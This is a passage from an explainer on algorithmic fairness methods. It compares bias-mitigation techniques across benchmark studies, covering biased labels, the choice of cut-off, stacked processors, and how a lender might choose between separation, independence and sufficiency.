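To measure this effect, researchers need both a biased label for training and a fairer label for testing for each person. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used simulated data. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, object that simulations are unlikely to be as complex as real prejudice. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, explains that researchers often add bias by changing labels at random within one group, whereas real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. Researchers may also build the same assumptions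 into the simulated data as into the method they are testing.

Lenders and Calders therefore collected real guesses and published the full study in 2023 as *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*. They started from an existing dataset of the habits and exam grades of 856 secondary-school pupils, half of them girls. The fairer label is whether the pupil passed the final exam, because every pupil could sit it, teachers usually mark to set criteria, and the pass rates were close, at 84.3% for girls and 80.8% for boys.

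To get the biased label, the researchers asked volunteers to predict the grades. Each participant saw the names of eight pupils and a few facts about each, such as study time and alcohol consumption, and had to rank the pupils and give each a grade. Some participants first saw material that encouraged a stereotype, such as three example pupils in which both boys had poor grades and the girl had a good one. The researchers expected bias against boys and had found it in a pilot study, where participants predicted a lower grade for some profiles when the pupil had a boy's name.

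If a predicted grade of 10 out of 20 counts as a pass, the guesses compare with the exam results as follows:

| | Guessed pass, passed | Guessed pass, failed | Guessed fail, passed | Guessed fail, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 319 | 56 | 42 | 11 |
| Boys | 267 | 44 | 79 | 38 |

Participants wrongly expected 79 boys to fail but only 42 girls.

The choice of label changes the verdict on some criteria and not others. Suppose that a model learns to reproduce the guesses perfectly. These are its gaps between girls and boys, in percentage points:

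| Gap | Scored on guesses | Scored on exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 11.2 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 29.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | 0.8 |

The model violates independence whichever labels are used, because its selection rate does not depend on them. But when the guesses are used as labels, it satisfies separation and sufficiency exactly, because it agrees with every guess. An evaluator who had only the guesses and cared about separation would approve a model that copies the participants' bias against boys.

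### What happens to the ranking of methods

Defrance and colleagues trained their methods on the guesses and tested them on both the guesses and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the exam results, so the ranking roughly reversed.

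The pupils' figures show how this can happen. A method can give girls and boys the same pass rate by changing 64 of the guesses. The table is based on choosing these at random from the relevant pupils' guesses.

| Change to the guesses | Selection gap, points | Accuracy on guesses | Accuracy on exam results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 100% | 74.2% |
| Pass 64 more boys | 0 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
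| Fail 64 more girls | 0 | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| Pass 32 more boys and fail 32 more girls | 0 | 92.5% | 72.9% |
| Pass everyone | 0 | 80.1% | 82.6% |

Passing more boys corrects some of the participants' mistakes, while failing more girls mostly adds new ones. The two changes look equally good when scored against the participants' guesses, but they differ by about eight points when scored against the exam results. Passing everyone is the least accurate choice when scored against the guesses and the most accurate when scored against the exam results.

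Lenders tested four methods on the same pupils and found that fairness does not always bring greater accuracy on the exam results. Massaging is a pre-processor that raises some labels in the disadvantaged group and lowers as many in the other. Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gap in pass rates and looked effective when tested on the guess-based labels, but on the exam results they were less accurate than a model with no fairness method. Lenders calls this "window dressing" because the methods equalised the pass rates without passing the right pupils. The fourth row of the table gives a possible reason for this effect of massaging.

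The size of the loss is uncertain, because Lenders also describes the model with no fairness method as the least accurate one. The experiment also converted the guesses differently, changing the labels of only the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked pupils in each set of eight, so the other four seem to have kept their real exam results.

Situation testing, which looks for people treated worse than similar people in the other group, gave more promising results, especially with logistic regression. The meta fair algorithm was reasonably accurate but left a large gap. Lenders used the default settings for these methods, so the order might differ with other settings.

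### How much 856 pupils can show

These experiments show that biased labels can reverse a ranking. They are much weaker evidence about which method is best, partly because so many pupils passed. A rule that passes everyone has no gap between groups in any selection or error rate, and it classifies 82.6% of pupils correctly. A method can therefore improve on both fairness and accuracy by becoming more lenient, without learning anything about who was judged unfairly. Future tests on these data should include the pass-everyone rule as a baseline.

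The samples are also small. If a study tests a model on every pupil once, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Only 67 girls and 82 boys failed, so the gap of 29.9 points in false positive rates has a margin of about 14 points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Friedler and colleagues found fairness methods sensitive to how researchers split the data. This is a greater problem with hundreds of people than with a million.

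The exam results are not free of bias either. Lenders acknowledges that pupils may have had unequal support, such as from family or private tutors. The argument for treating them as fair also concerns only sex, but Defrance and colleagues used parents' education as a second sensitive attribute.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) later found the same kind of reversal, though on the same pupils. In its method, the user describes how the labels became biased instead of choosing a fairness criterion. For example, the user might specify that staff wrongly refused 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. During training, the model predicts the fair label, a small program applies the described bias to that prediction, and the result is compared with the biased label. Afterwards, the user can remove the program and keep the model.

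When tested on the exam results, this method had a higher F1 score than massaging or Error Parity. When tested on the guesses, the other two wrongly appeared better. The comparison favours the new method because it used the error rate of the guesses for each sex, which the researchers assumed they knew, and the other two did not. The F1 score also favours lenient rules. If passing is the positive class, a rule that passes everyone scores 90.5%.

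Adriaensen and colleagues also used simulated data in which the groups had different outcomes before any bias. Massaging and Error Parity, which both aimed for independence, removed the whole gap in selection rates. The new method removed only the part due to biased labels, if the user specified roughly the right amount of bias.

The other real dataset contains celebrity photographs. Earlier researchers had corrected one of its labels, whether the mouth is slightly open. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10% over training on the original ones, and the new method achieved part of that improvement using only the original labels. It did better when it corrected for three related attributes, such as smiling, than for one. These results are evidence that the method works on a much larger problem, but none of the three attributes defines a social group that discrimination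 law would protect.

How much doubt the reversal casts on other rankings depends on where their labels come from. Defrance and colleagues consider the census labels free of this kind of bias because they record facts such as insurance coverage. The same objection therefore does not apply to their results for the health insurance task. It does apply to hiring data that record whom a manager chose and to lending data that record whom the bank approved.

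A bank that trains on repayment instead avoids relying on its staff's opinions, but it has repayment data only for the people it approved. This is selection bias, and it may need a different remedy. Legast, Fouss and Calders added controlled amounts of label bias and selection bias to real datasets with little discrimination, then tested reweighing, massaging and leaving out the sensitive attribute. They found that how well these methods work depends on the type of bias and on other features of the dataset.

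## Does any method come out best on every criterion?

No broad comparison has found a fairness method that performs best on every criterion across different datasets. Nine studies published between 2019 and 2026 tested methods on data ranging from loan records to intensive care records. In all nine, the best method depended on the metric, and several studies found that some methods left a wider fairness gap than the unconstrained model did. Their findings differ on how often methods fail, whether combining them helps, and which stage of intervention works best.

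### Nine comparisons

In a 2019 benchmark of four methods, Friedler and colleagues found that fairness results changed with how they prepared the data and how they split them into training and test sets. Jones, Hickey and colleagues at the credit bureau Experian pointed out in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) that the benchmark did not cover the cut-off that turns scores into decisions, or how results change when a method is set to enforce fairness more strongly. They varied both the cut-off and the strength of enforcement in 28 modelling pipelines.

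Neither study included post-processing, but three studies from 2022 did. Islam, Fariha and colleagues, in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 13 methods in 18 variants and added errors to the training data to see which methods could handle them. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine methods alone and in 50 combinations. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*.

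Most of the newest studies concern medicine. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, used seven health datasets. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, predicted strokes, and Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted deaths in intensive care. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, used the usual datasets to compare eight established methods with eight that get the prediction from a large language model.

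| Study | Methods | Data | Fairness metrics | Every method scored on every metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | 4 | 9 pairings of dataset and sensitive attribute | 5 to 8, by later counts | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | 28 pipelines, 7 of them unconstrained | 3 real and 4 artificial datasets | 2 | Yes, but the choice of winners used only one |
| Islam and colleagues | 18 variants | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit | 5 | Yes |
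| Ghai and colleagues | 9, plus 50 combinations | 4 datasets | 9 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 17 | 8 tasks | 4 | Yes |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | 12 | 7 health datasets | 11 | Yes, but the rankings compare methods only within a stage |
| Li and colleagues | 8 established, 8 with language models | 6 tasks from 3 datasets | 3 | Yes |
| Souligne and colleagues | 12, plus combinations | 1 clinical task and artificial data | 2 main ones | Yes, but the detailed tables show only selected winners |
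| Noman and colleagues | 4, one of them a control | 1 hospital dataset | True and false positive rates by group | Yes |

Sufficiency is still the least tested of the basic criteria. Five of these studies (Jones et al., Islam et al., Li et al., Souligne et al. and Noman et al.) report no results for it, so their findings mostly concern independence and separation.

### Different metrics, different winners

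The clearest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who averaged each established method's results over four base models and three random splits. The table shows their results for the Adult dataset, with groups defined by sex. The last column averages the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps cannot cancel. Bold marks the smallest gap in each column.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy, % | Selection gap, points | True positive gap, points | Average error-rate gap, points |
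|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 84.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Correlation tuning | Adjusts correlations in the training data | 84.5 | 13.3 | **2.8** | 3.7 |
| LTDD | Removes the parts of features linked to sex | 84.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| FairMask | Alters the recorded sex before prediction | 84.9 | 17.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against an adversary that guesses sex | 84.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 11.7 |
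| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 84.4 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| MirrorFair | Combines models trained on true and flipped sex | 84.7 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts decisions to equalise error rates | 82.6 | 10.5 | 3.7 | **2.6** |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions | 77.6 | **3.6** | 15.7 | 11.8 |

A different method does best in each column. Reject option classification does best on independence but worst in the last column. Adversarial debiasing comes second on independence but more than doubles the gap in true positive rates. The last column implies that it cut the gap in false positive rates from 7.6 points to 1.6, so the disparity grew only among people with the higher income.

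Unequal base rates probably explain this, as they did in Rivas and Frank's experiment on the same data. According to Islam and colleagues, 32% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult have the higher income. Li and colleagues publish only the size of each gap, not its direction, but the figures are consistent with a model that came to classify high-earning women correctly more often than high-earning men.

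Across the six tasks and three metrics, the equalized odds processor had the smallest gap in eight of 18 comparisons, adversarial debiasing in four, and correlation tuning and MAAT in two each. A single method can have the smallest gap on all three metrics for a given dataset, as the equalized odds processor did on both COMPAS tasks. It was also the least accurate of the eight methods on those tasks, about four points below the unconstrained model.

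A loss of accuracy can change the choice of method even when the fairness ranking is clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the equalized odds processor reduced the gap in true positive rates from 11.2 points to 2.6 and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Correlation tuning reduced the gap to 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so many users would accept its slightly wider gap.

On the health data, Criscuolo and colleagues looked for the best method at each stage, separately for datasets with skewed and partly balanced groups and outcomes. The equalized odds processor was the best post-processor on most of the 11 metrics. Optimized pre-processing, which edits features and labels while limiting how much they change, often led among the pre-processors, but neither method led on all 11. Most differences were not statistically significant, so ranking first on a metric is often weak evidence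 that a method is better than the runner-up.

Ghai and colleagues found that the best of their 60 options was "mostly unique" for each fairness metric. All 60 used logistic regression or another linear model, so differences between types of base model cannot explain the changes in ranking. But each score is an average over only three random splits, and picking the best of 60 options favours those that scored well by luck, so some of the variety among the winners could be chance.

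### Winners that depend on the cut-off

Even with the criterion fixed, changing the cut-off can change which model is best. Jones and colleagues looked for the most accurate model with a selection-rate ratio above 0.8, as in the 80 percent rule, once using a cut-off of 0.5 and once using a cut-off chosen to select about 20% of people. The best model differed between the two cut-offs on seven of the eight tasks, counting Adult twice, for sex and race.

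The winners on Adult with groups defined by sex also show what a ranking on one criterion can miss:

| Cut-off | Winner | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio | True positive gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neural network with a fairness penalty | 84% | 0.81 | 26 |
| Selects about 20% | Logistic regression with a fairness constraint | 82% | 0.92 | 32 |

The unconstrained models in the study generally had gaps in true positive rate of about 10 points or less. Someone who wanted equal opportunity would therefore have done better with no processor than with either winner. The published figures for each winner also come from its most accurate test run, so a user should expect lower accuracy.

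To avoid choosing a cut-off, Jones and colleagues proposed a measure called fair efficiency. For any metric m, scaled so that 1 is best, they average over every cut-off τ and every strength λ of the processor:

K(m) = ∫∫ m(λ, τ) dτ dλ, with both variables running from 0 to 1

They then combine the average for predictive performance, K(p), with the average for fairness, K(f):

fair efficiency = 2 × K(p) × K(f) / (K(p) + K(f))

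This is the harmonic mean, so a high value requires both averages to be high. By this measure, the unconstrained models were competitive with the fairness processors, although they almost never reached a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 at the fixed cut-offs. One reason may be that the measure weights all cut-offs equally, including very low ones that approve nearly everyone and leave almost no gap between groups. A lender will use only a narrow range of cut-offs, and the method that works best in that range may have a mediocre average.

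The cut-off also matters for Noman and colleagues' hospital results. Their base model, a neural network for sequences, predicted deaths among 4,400 intensive care stays, 494 of which ended in death. A positive prediction here is a prediction of death, so a low true positive rate means the model misses many deaths.

Reweighting brought false positive rates close to zero for every ethnic group, sex and type of insurance. Rates that low leave almost no room for a gap, so reweighting would rank as the fairest method on false positives alone. But its true positive rates ranged from about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with about 70% to 96% for the other models. This problem did not show up in accuracy, because predicting that everyone survives would be right for 89% of stays.

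At a cut-off of 0.5, these rates imply that the unconstrained model flagged about 30% of patients and the reweighted model about 3%. The reweighted model still ranked patients well, so a lower cut-off might identify many of the patients whose deaths it missed. The result is good evidence against using reweighting with that cut-off. A fair test of the method itself would have each model flag the same share of patients, much as the credit-scoring study held approval rates nearly constant.

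Noman and colleagues also retrained the last layers of the network on a sample with equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. This reduced the false positive rate from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients, and from 23% to 18% for the other two insurance groups, while true positive rates stayed around 80% or higher. Results by ethnicity alone still hid large differences. The model correctly predicted 80.5% of deaths among Black patients overall, but 94.4% among Black women with Medicare and 40.0% among Black women in the "other" insurance group, although the 40.0% figure is based on only five deaths.

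### When a processor does worse than nothing

Souligne and colleagues report the most discouraging results. They predicted two-year stroke risk for patients with an irregular heartbeat, using seven base models and four groups defined by race and gender. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single processor reduced the gap in equalized odds, and 27.4% reduced the gap in selection rates. On average, the two gaps grew by 7.2 and 6.1 points.

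Islam and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that every method improved the metric it targeted. Differences in study design can explain much of this conflict. *FairSelect* scores every method on the same two gaps, although several have other aims, such as making probabilities more accurate within each group or creating artificial examples of rare cases. The low success rate on those gaps is useful information for someone who wants to close them, but it does not mean that the methods failed at their own tasks.

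The stroke study's test was also harder because its training and test patients came from different states and years, with stroke rates of 7.1% in the training data and 14.8% in the test data. Islam and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their training and test data came from the same population. Souligne and colleagues created artificial datasets, each with the kind of bias that one processor was built to correct. On these datasets, single processors reduced the equalized odds gap by 1.8 points and the selection gap by 1.5 points on average. Processors may therefore work when their assumptions hold but fail on real data with other problems.

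Small groups make the stroke figures imprecise. The test set has 679 Black patients, and if their stroke rate matched the overall rate, there would be only about 50 strokes among them for each sex. A true positive rate based on 50 cases can be off by as much as 14 percentage points either way.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. The unconstrained decision tree has an equalized odds gap of 100 points, which would require one group to have a rate of 100% and another a rate of zero. For support vector machines, one table gives an unconstrained gap of 17.4 points, while another shows a combination of processors reducing the gap by 36.2 points, to 13.8. That would require a starting gap of 50 points. Starting from 17.4 points, the reduction is only 3.6.

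Other studies confirm that processors can backfire, though less often. Chen and colleagues found that the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios they tested and worsened both fairness and predictive performance in 25%. No method achieved the best trade-off in every scenario, and the most successful one beat the others in only 30%.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing left a wider gap than the unconstrained model in 8 of the 18 combinations of task and metric. But five of the eight established methods narrowed the gap in all 18: correlation tuning, FairMask, MAAT, MirrorFair and the equalized odds processor. These figures are averages, so individual runs may have had the opposite result. Even so, a user who mainly wants to avoid widening the gap has more methods to choose from than one who wants a method that always performs best.

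The unconstrained model can even score best on a fairness metric. Criscuolo and colleagues compared methods on 11 metrics at three stages for two categories of dataset, for a total of 66 comparisons. The unconstrained model was best in nine of them, as measured by the difference between groups, the ratio or both. On their best-balanced dataset, some base models met all 11 fairness standards without any processor.

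A processor can also narrow a gap by making predictions worse. Ghai and colleagues examined 13 of the options in *Cascaded Debiasing* that reduced the gap in false negative rates on Adult, and found that 10 raised the false negative rate for at least one group. Someone with a high income could therefore be more likely to receive an unfavourable prediction even though the gap had shrunk. They argue that fairness metrics should reward methods that reduce errors for every group.

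On data about heart attack patients, optimized pre-processing raised the number of fairness standards met to nine, from between four and six. But the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted fell from 95.9% to 35.8%.

### Do several processors work better than one?

If a processor at one stage leaves part of a gap, another at a later stage might remove the rest. Ghai and colleagues found some support for this. The share of group fairness gaps below one percentage point rose from 2% with no processor to 12% with three. Two processors usually gave better fairness than one, but one did better in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third did not improve fairness further by this count, and it made accuracy or the F1 score worse in 75% of comparisons.

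With three processors instead of none, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the other group. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 6 points to about 12, even as many other gaps shrank.

Combinations dominated the top ten for each fairness metric, and Ghai and colleagues take this as evidence in favour of combining methods. The evidence is weak, because combinations make up 50 of the 60 options and would fill about eight of the ten places if the order were random. They filled nine, for example, on the metric for whether similar people get similar predictions. Results also depended heavily on which processors were combined. One combination of three processors appeared in the top ten more often than any other. Replacing only its post-processor, reject option classification, with the equalized odds processor produced the combination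 that appeared most often in the bottom ten.

Souligne and colleagues found larger average gains from combinations on their artificial data, but not on the stroke data, where only 26.2% of combinations reduced the equalized odds gap. The average gap on the stroke data grew by 16.3 points, more than twice the increase with single processors. The best combinations were much better than average. With random forests, reweighting followed by an ensemble trained on balanced samples cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 and lowered AUC by about one point.

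Such winners show that a good combination exists for those test data, but a user might not have been able to identify it beforehand. The winner therefore needs to be tested again on new data.

### Language models as classifiers

Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the usual classifiers. They turned each person's record into text and gave the model 16 labelled examples to learn from. The eight language-model methods differ mainly in how they choose or alter these examples.

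With GPT-4o-mini, these methods did worse on average than the established ones, which had 48% smaller selection gaps, 60% smaller true positive gaps and 11% higher accuracy. The overall result on the Adult dataset was the same with GPT-5 and three other stronger models. Much more capable models have come out since, so the study is better evidence about learning from 16 examples than about what language models can do in 2026.

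The averages hide very uneven results. One method chose half its examples from each group and half with each outcome. On COMPAS, when groups were defined by sex, it had a selection gap of 1.5 points and an accuracy of 64.0%. The equalized odds processor did worse on both, with 4.0 points and 60.9%. But when groups were defined by race, the first method's selection gap was 55.1 points. A user who knew only its results by sex could have chosen a model with a severe racial disparity.

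Earlier papers reported better results for language-model methods, which Li and colleagues attribute to test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. Moving from these balanced test sets to natural ones increased the average selection gap by 138%, the average true positive gap by 50% and the average error-rate gap by 36%.

The selection gap should grow the most, because a balanced test set removes the difference in base rates. Part of the increase in the true positive gap may be noise, because random variation makes absolute gaps larger in small groups. A natural sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about 20 high-earning women, while a balanced sample contains 128.

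Fine-tuning a language model on the full training set helped considerably. The fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the established methods, but they had better predictive performance in 37.5% of comparisons.

### Is one stage of intervention better?

The studies seem to conflict most over post-processing. Islam and colleagues found that it was on average 2% to 5% less accurate than pre-processing or in-processing aimed at the same metrics. They attribute this to the fact that post-processing uses only the model's output and the group, not the other features. Cruz and Hardt found that post-processing matched or beat every other method at the same slack.

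The two studies tested different procedures. Islam and colleagues applied standard post-processors to logistic regression and compared the results without matching the remaining gaps, while Cruz and Hardt chose the most accurate model available and matched the gaps. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the equalized odds processor had the smallest average error-rate gap but also lost noticeable accuracy.

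The same processor had done badly in the credit-scoring study, possibly because the study had few young applicants and used a common cut-off. The groups defined by sex or race in Adult and COMPAS are much larger.

When methods have different targets, a larger loss of accuracy does not show that a method is worse. On Adult, Islam and colleagues found that methods aimed at independence lost more accuracy than those aimed at separation. The unconstrained model already had fairly small gaps in error rates but a very low selection-rate ratio, so the independence methods had to change its predictions more.

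The evidence on in-processing is just as mixed. In the study by Jones and colleagues, in-processors produced the most accurate model with a selection-rate ratio above 0.8 in 13 of 16 comparisons, and reweighting did so in the other three. Yet two in-processors were among the worst by fair efficiency, and the researchers saw no clear advantage for either stage. The comparisons may also have favoured in-processing, because most in-processors had an adjustable strength that could be set to bring the ratio just above 0.8, while reweighting was either on or off.

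Results can differ more within a stage than between stages. Li and colleagues tested two post-processors on Adult with groups defined by sex, and found average error-rate gaps of 2.6 and 11.8 points, the smallest and largest of the eight established methods. A user therefore can't infer much about a method's results from the fact that it is a post-processor.

Post-processing did have one advantage, which Islam and colleagues found when they introduced errors into half of the COMPAS training records of African-American defendants and 10% of the others. Swapped or noisy values for age and prior convictions had little effect on the fairness of post-processors. Post-processors were most vulnerable when the researchers deleted race and outcome labels and filled them in with estimates, which reduced accuracy by 2% to 5% and fairness on their target metrics by 5% to 10%.

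Most pre-processors and in-processors lost 5% to 10% of accuracy, and those aimed at equal error rates lost 8% to 20% of fairness on their target metrics. Post-processors were also less sensitive to the choice of base model. An organisation with unreliable records for one group might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for this stability.

Learned fair representations, a pre-processor, shows how much the set-up can affect a method's results. It lost a lot of accuracy in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. Criscuolo and colleagues also found its performance extremely poor initially, but they ranked it first for predictive performance on health data after giving it a balanced sample of about 1,000 people, keeping only the most relevant features and repeatedly adjusting its main setting. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so its first place partly reflects the extra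 preparation.

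## How can someone with a goal use a comparison to choose?

Because no method comes out best on every criterion, a lender has to start from its own goal. It can then use a comparison in six steps:

1. State the harm to avoid: who suffers it, and which decision causes it.
2. Choose a criterion that compares how often each group suffers that harm, and a metric in which opposite gaps cannot cancel.
3. Drop the methods that the lender cannot use.
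4. Set a limit on the gap.
5. Among the methods within the limit, take the one that performs best, as Defrance and colleagues do.
6. Compare that method with the unconstrained model on the other criteria and look for damage.

The wording of the harm determines which people to count. If the harm is that creditworthy people miss out on loans, the lender should look at everyone who would repay and compare true positive rates. If the harm is that customers take on debts they cannot repay, the lender could look at everyone it approves and compare positive predictive values.

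Dropping unusable methods can greatly shorten the list, especially for a lender that can neither retrain its model nor use group membership in its decisions. A method can also be unusable for practical reasons. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) planned to test seven post-processors on a Canadian college's records but dropped xOrder. xOrder works with only two groups, and they estimated that a single comparison on their data would take months of computing.

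The limit has to suit the amount of data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that comparing a gap with a fixed limit causes false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It proposes statistical tests that account for group size and identify the smallest disparity detectable in the data. With the running example's 200 applicants, the 8.3-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the lender could not tell whether the true gap was within a 5-point limit. With 20,000 applicants, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

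### Two goals, two methods

Suppose the lender can retrain its model but is not allowed to use group membership when it makes decisions. The table gives invented results for five methods, with gaps in percentage points. For simplicity, the example again uses 200 applicants and ignores sampling error.

| Method | Errors among 200 | True positive gap | Predictive value gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
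| Unconstrained | 42 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 18 |
| Reweighted data | 44 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 12 |
| Adversary | 54 | 0 | 15.1 | 10 |
| Fairness constraint | 43 | 20.0 | 0.9 | 31 |
| Fairness penalty | 45 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 21 |
| Separate cut-offs | 43 | 0 | 14.6 | 11 |

The lender has to drop the separate cut-offs because they depend on group membership. If it wants creditworthy people in both groups to have the same chance of a loan, it might limit the true positive gap to 5 points. The model trained on reweighted data and the one trained with the adversary both meet this limit, and the reweighted model makes ten fewer errors. With the reweighted model, slightly more of the people approved in group B would default (31%, up from 29% with the unconstrained model).

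If the lender wants approved customers in both groups to face the same risk of default, it might limit the predictive value gap to 5 points. Only the fairness constraint meets this limit, but the check for damage shows that it refuses 14 of the 40 creditworthy people in group B, while the unconstrained model refuses 10. If the lender cannot accept this, it could raise the limit to 6 points and use the fairness penalty, which has narrower gaps on both criteria than the unconstrained model but makes three more errors. Both methods differ from the one chosen for the first goal.

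### The case for separation alone in lending

Kozodoi and colleagues think lenders can rely on one criterion, separation. Under American law, demographic characteristics should not influence lending, and they infer that the law's social purpose is equal opportunity for financial well-being. Separation covers both mistakes that can harm a customer, wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one, and it allows approval rates to differ between groups when repayment rates do.

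They object to independence because it can hurt the people it is supposed to help. If fewer people in one group can repay, equal approval rates will lead to more defaults in that group, which is typically the historically disadvantaged one. A default can do more harm than a refusal, so the financial gap between the groups could widen.

Kozodoi and colleagues reject sufficiency partly because it allows a lender to refuse creditworthy people more often in one group than in another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes how a bank could do this deliberately by basing its risk scores on applicants' neighbourhoods and ignoring their income and credit history. If members of both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. Kozodoi and colleagues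 add that ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency, so accepting it as the standard would mostly endorse current lending, which they consider unfair based on earlier research.

The argument is specific to lending. Kozodoi and colleagues say that separation would be inadequate where everyone prefers the same decision, as in college admissions, and that the choice of criterion belongs in a wider public debate.

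Their objection to independence also applies to separation, though less strongly. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so separation holds exactly. Eight of the 100 applicants in group A would be approved and then default, compared with 12 in group B. Among approved customers, the default rates would be 14% and 27%. A lender that worries most about unaffordable debt therefore has a reason to watch predictive values, even if it accepts the rest of the argument.

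### Limits on several criteria

Someone can also limit several gaps at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* tests this on COMPAS, with two groups, and on census income data, with five. The researchers limited every gap in the table except the last to 5 points. The false omission rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who are actually positive.

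| Measure | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Census, before | Census, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 68 | 61 | 79 | 69 |
| Selection gap | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| True positive gap | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| False positive gap | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Predictive value gap | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| False omission gap | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

The researchers count the predictive value gaps of 7 points as meeting the limit because they are within two standard deviations of it.

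Limiting one gap can widen another. A method that limited only the selection gap lost about one point of accuracy on each dataset, but the predictive value gap grew from 7 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 23 to 35 on the census data. Limiting all four gaps prevented this, but accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. A better procedure would probably not have avoided that loss, because even a rule fitted to the test data itself was at most about a point more accurate.

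A long list of limits can also seem complete when it isn't. The false omission gap, which had no limit, grew by 12 points on COMPAS and 15 on the census data. In another census experiment, the researchers limited this gap and the gaps in true positive rate and predictive value to 10 points each. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%, the selection gap doubled to 48 points, and the false positive gap rose from 9 to 57 points.

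Requiring exact equality is even worse. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) defines combined parity, a constraint that requires both independence and separation. When groups repay at different rates, a lender can satisfy both exactly only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes its decisions no better than chance. It is safer to set limits on the harms the lender has named and use the remaining criteria as checks.

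### One combined score

With a single score, the lender would not have to choose among criteria. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) uses one because a model can do better than another on one fairness metric and worse on the next. Its score, generational distance, averages how far a model's performance and fairness metrics are from their ideal values. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) describes a weighted score, contextual fairness, which combines several fairness measures.

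A score always produces a ranking, and explicit weights show the lender's priorities. But a small gap on one criterion can offset a large gap on another. In the invented grid, the fairness penalty has the lowest average of the true positive and predictive value gaps, at 6.6 points, although it misses the 5-point limit for both goals. Tripling the weight of the true positive gap would put the adversary first among the usable methods, despite its 54 errors.

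If a combined score also includes performance, differences in accuracy could easily outweigh differences in fairness unless the researcher rescales the metrics. For example, a model with 80% accuracy is 20 points from the ideal, while a model with a 5-point selection gap is 5 points from it. Combined scores are therefore more useful for narrowing a long list than for making the final choice.

### The case against targeting error rates

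Some critics reject equal error rates as a target. In the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates, even if the lender estimates everyone's risk accurately and treats equally risky people alike. They call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose that each applicant has either an 80% or a 30% chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone with a chance above 50%:

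| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 80% chance (approved) | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance (refused) | 40 | 80 |
| Expected repayers | 60 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 16/40 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 4/60 = 7% |

People with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision, yet the two groups' true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points. The lender could close this gap by refusing half of group A's good risks, most of whom would have repaid, or by approving about 53 people in group B with a 30% chance of repaying, about 37 of whom would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that enforcing equal error rates can harm members of every group.

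They would instead have the lender estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if these help, and apply one cut-off to everyone. They point out that women are usually less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime later, so a gender-neutral score can overstate women's risk. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a bank that might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

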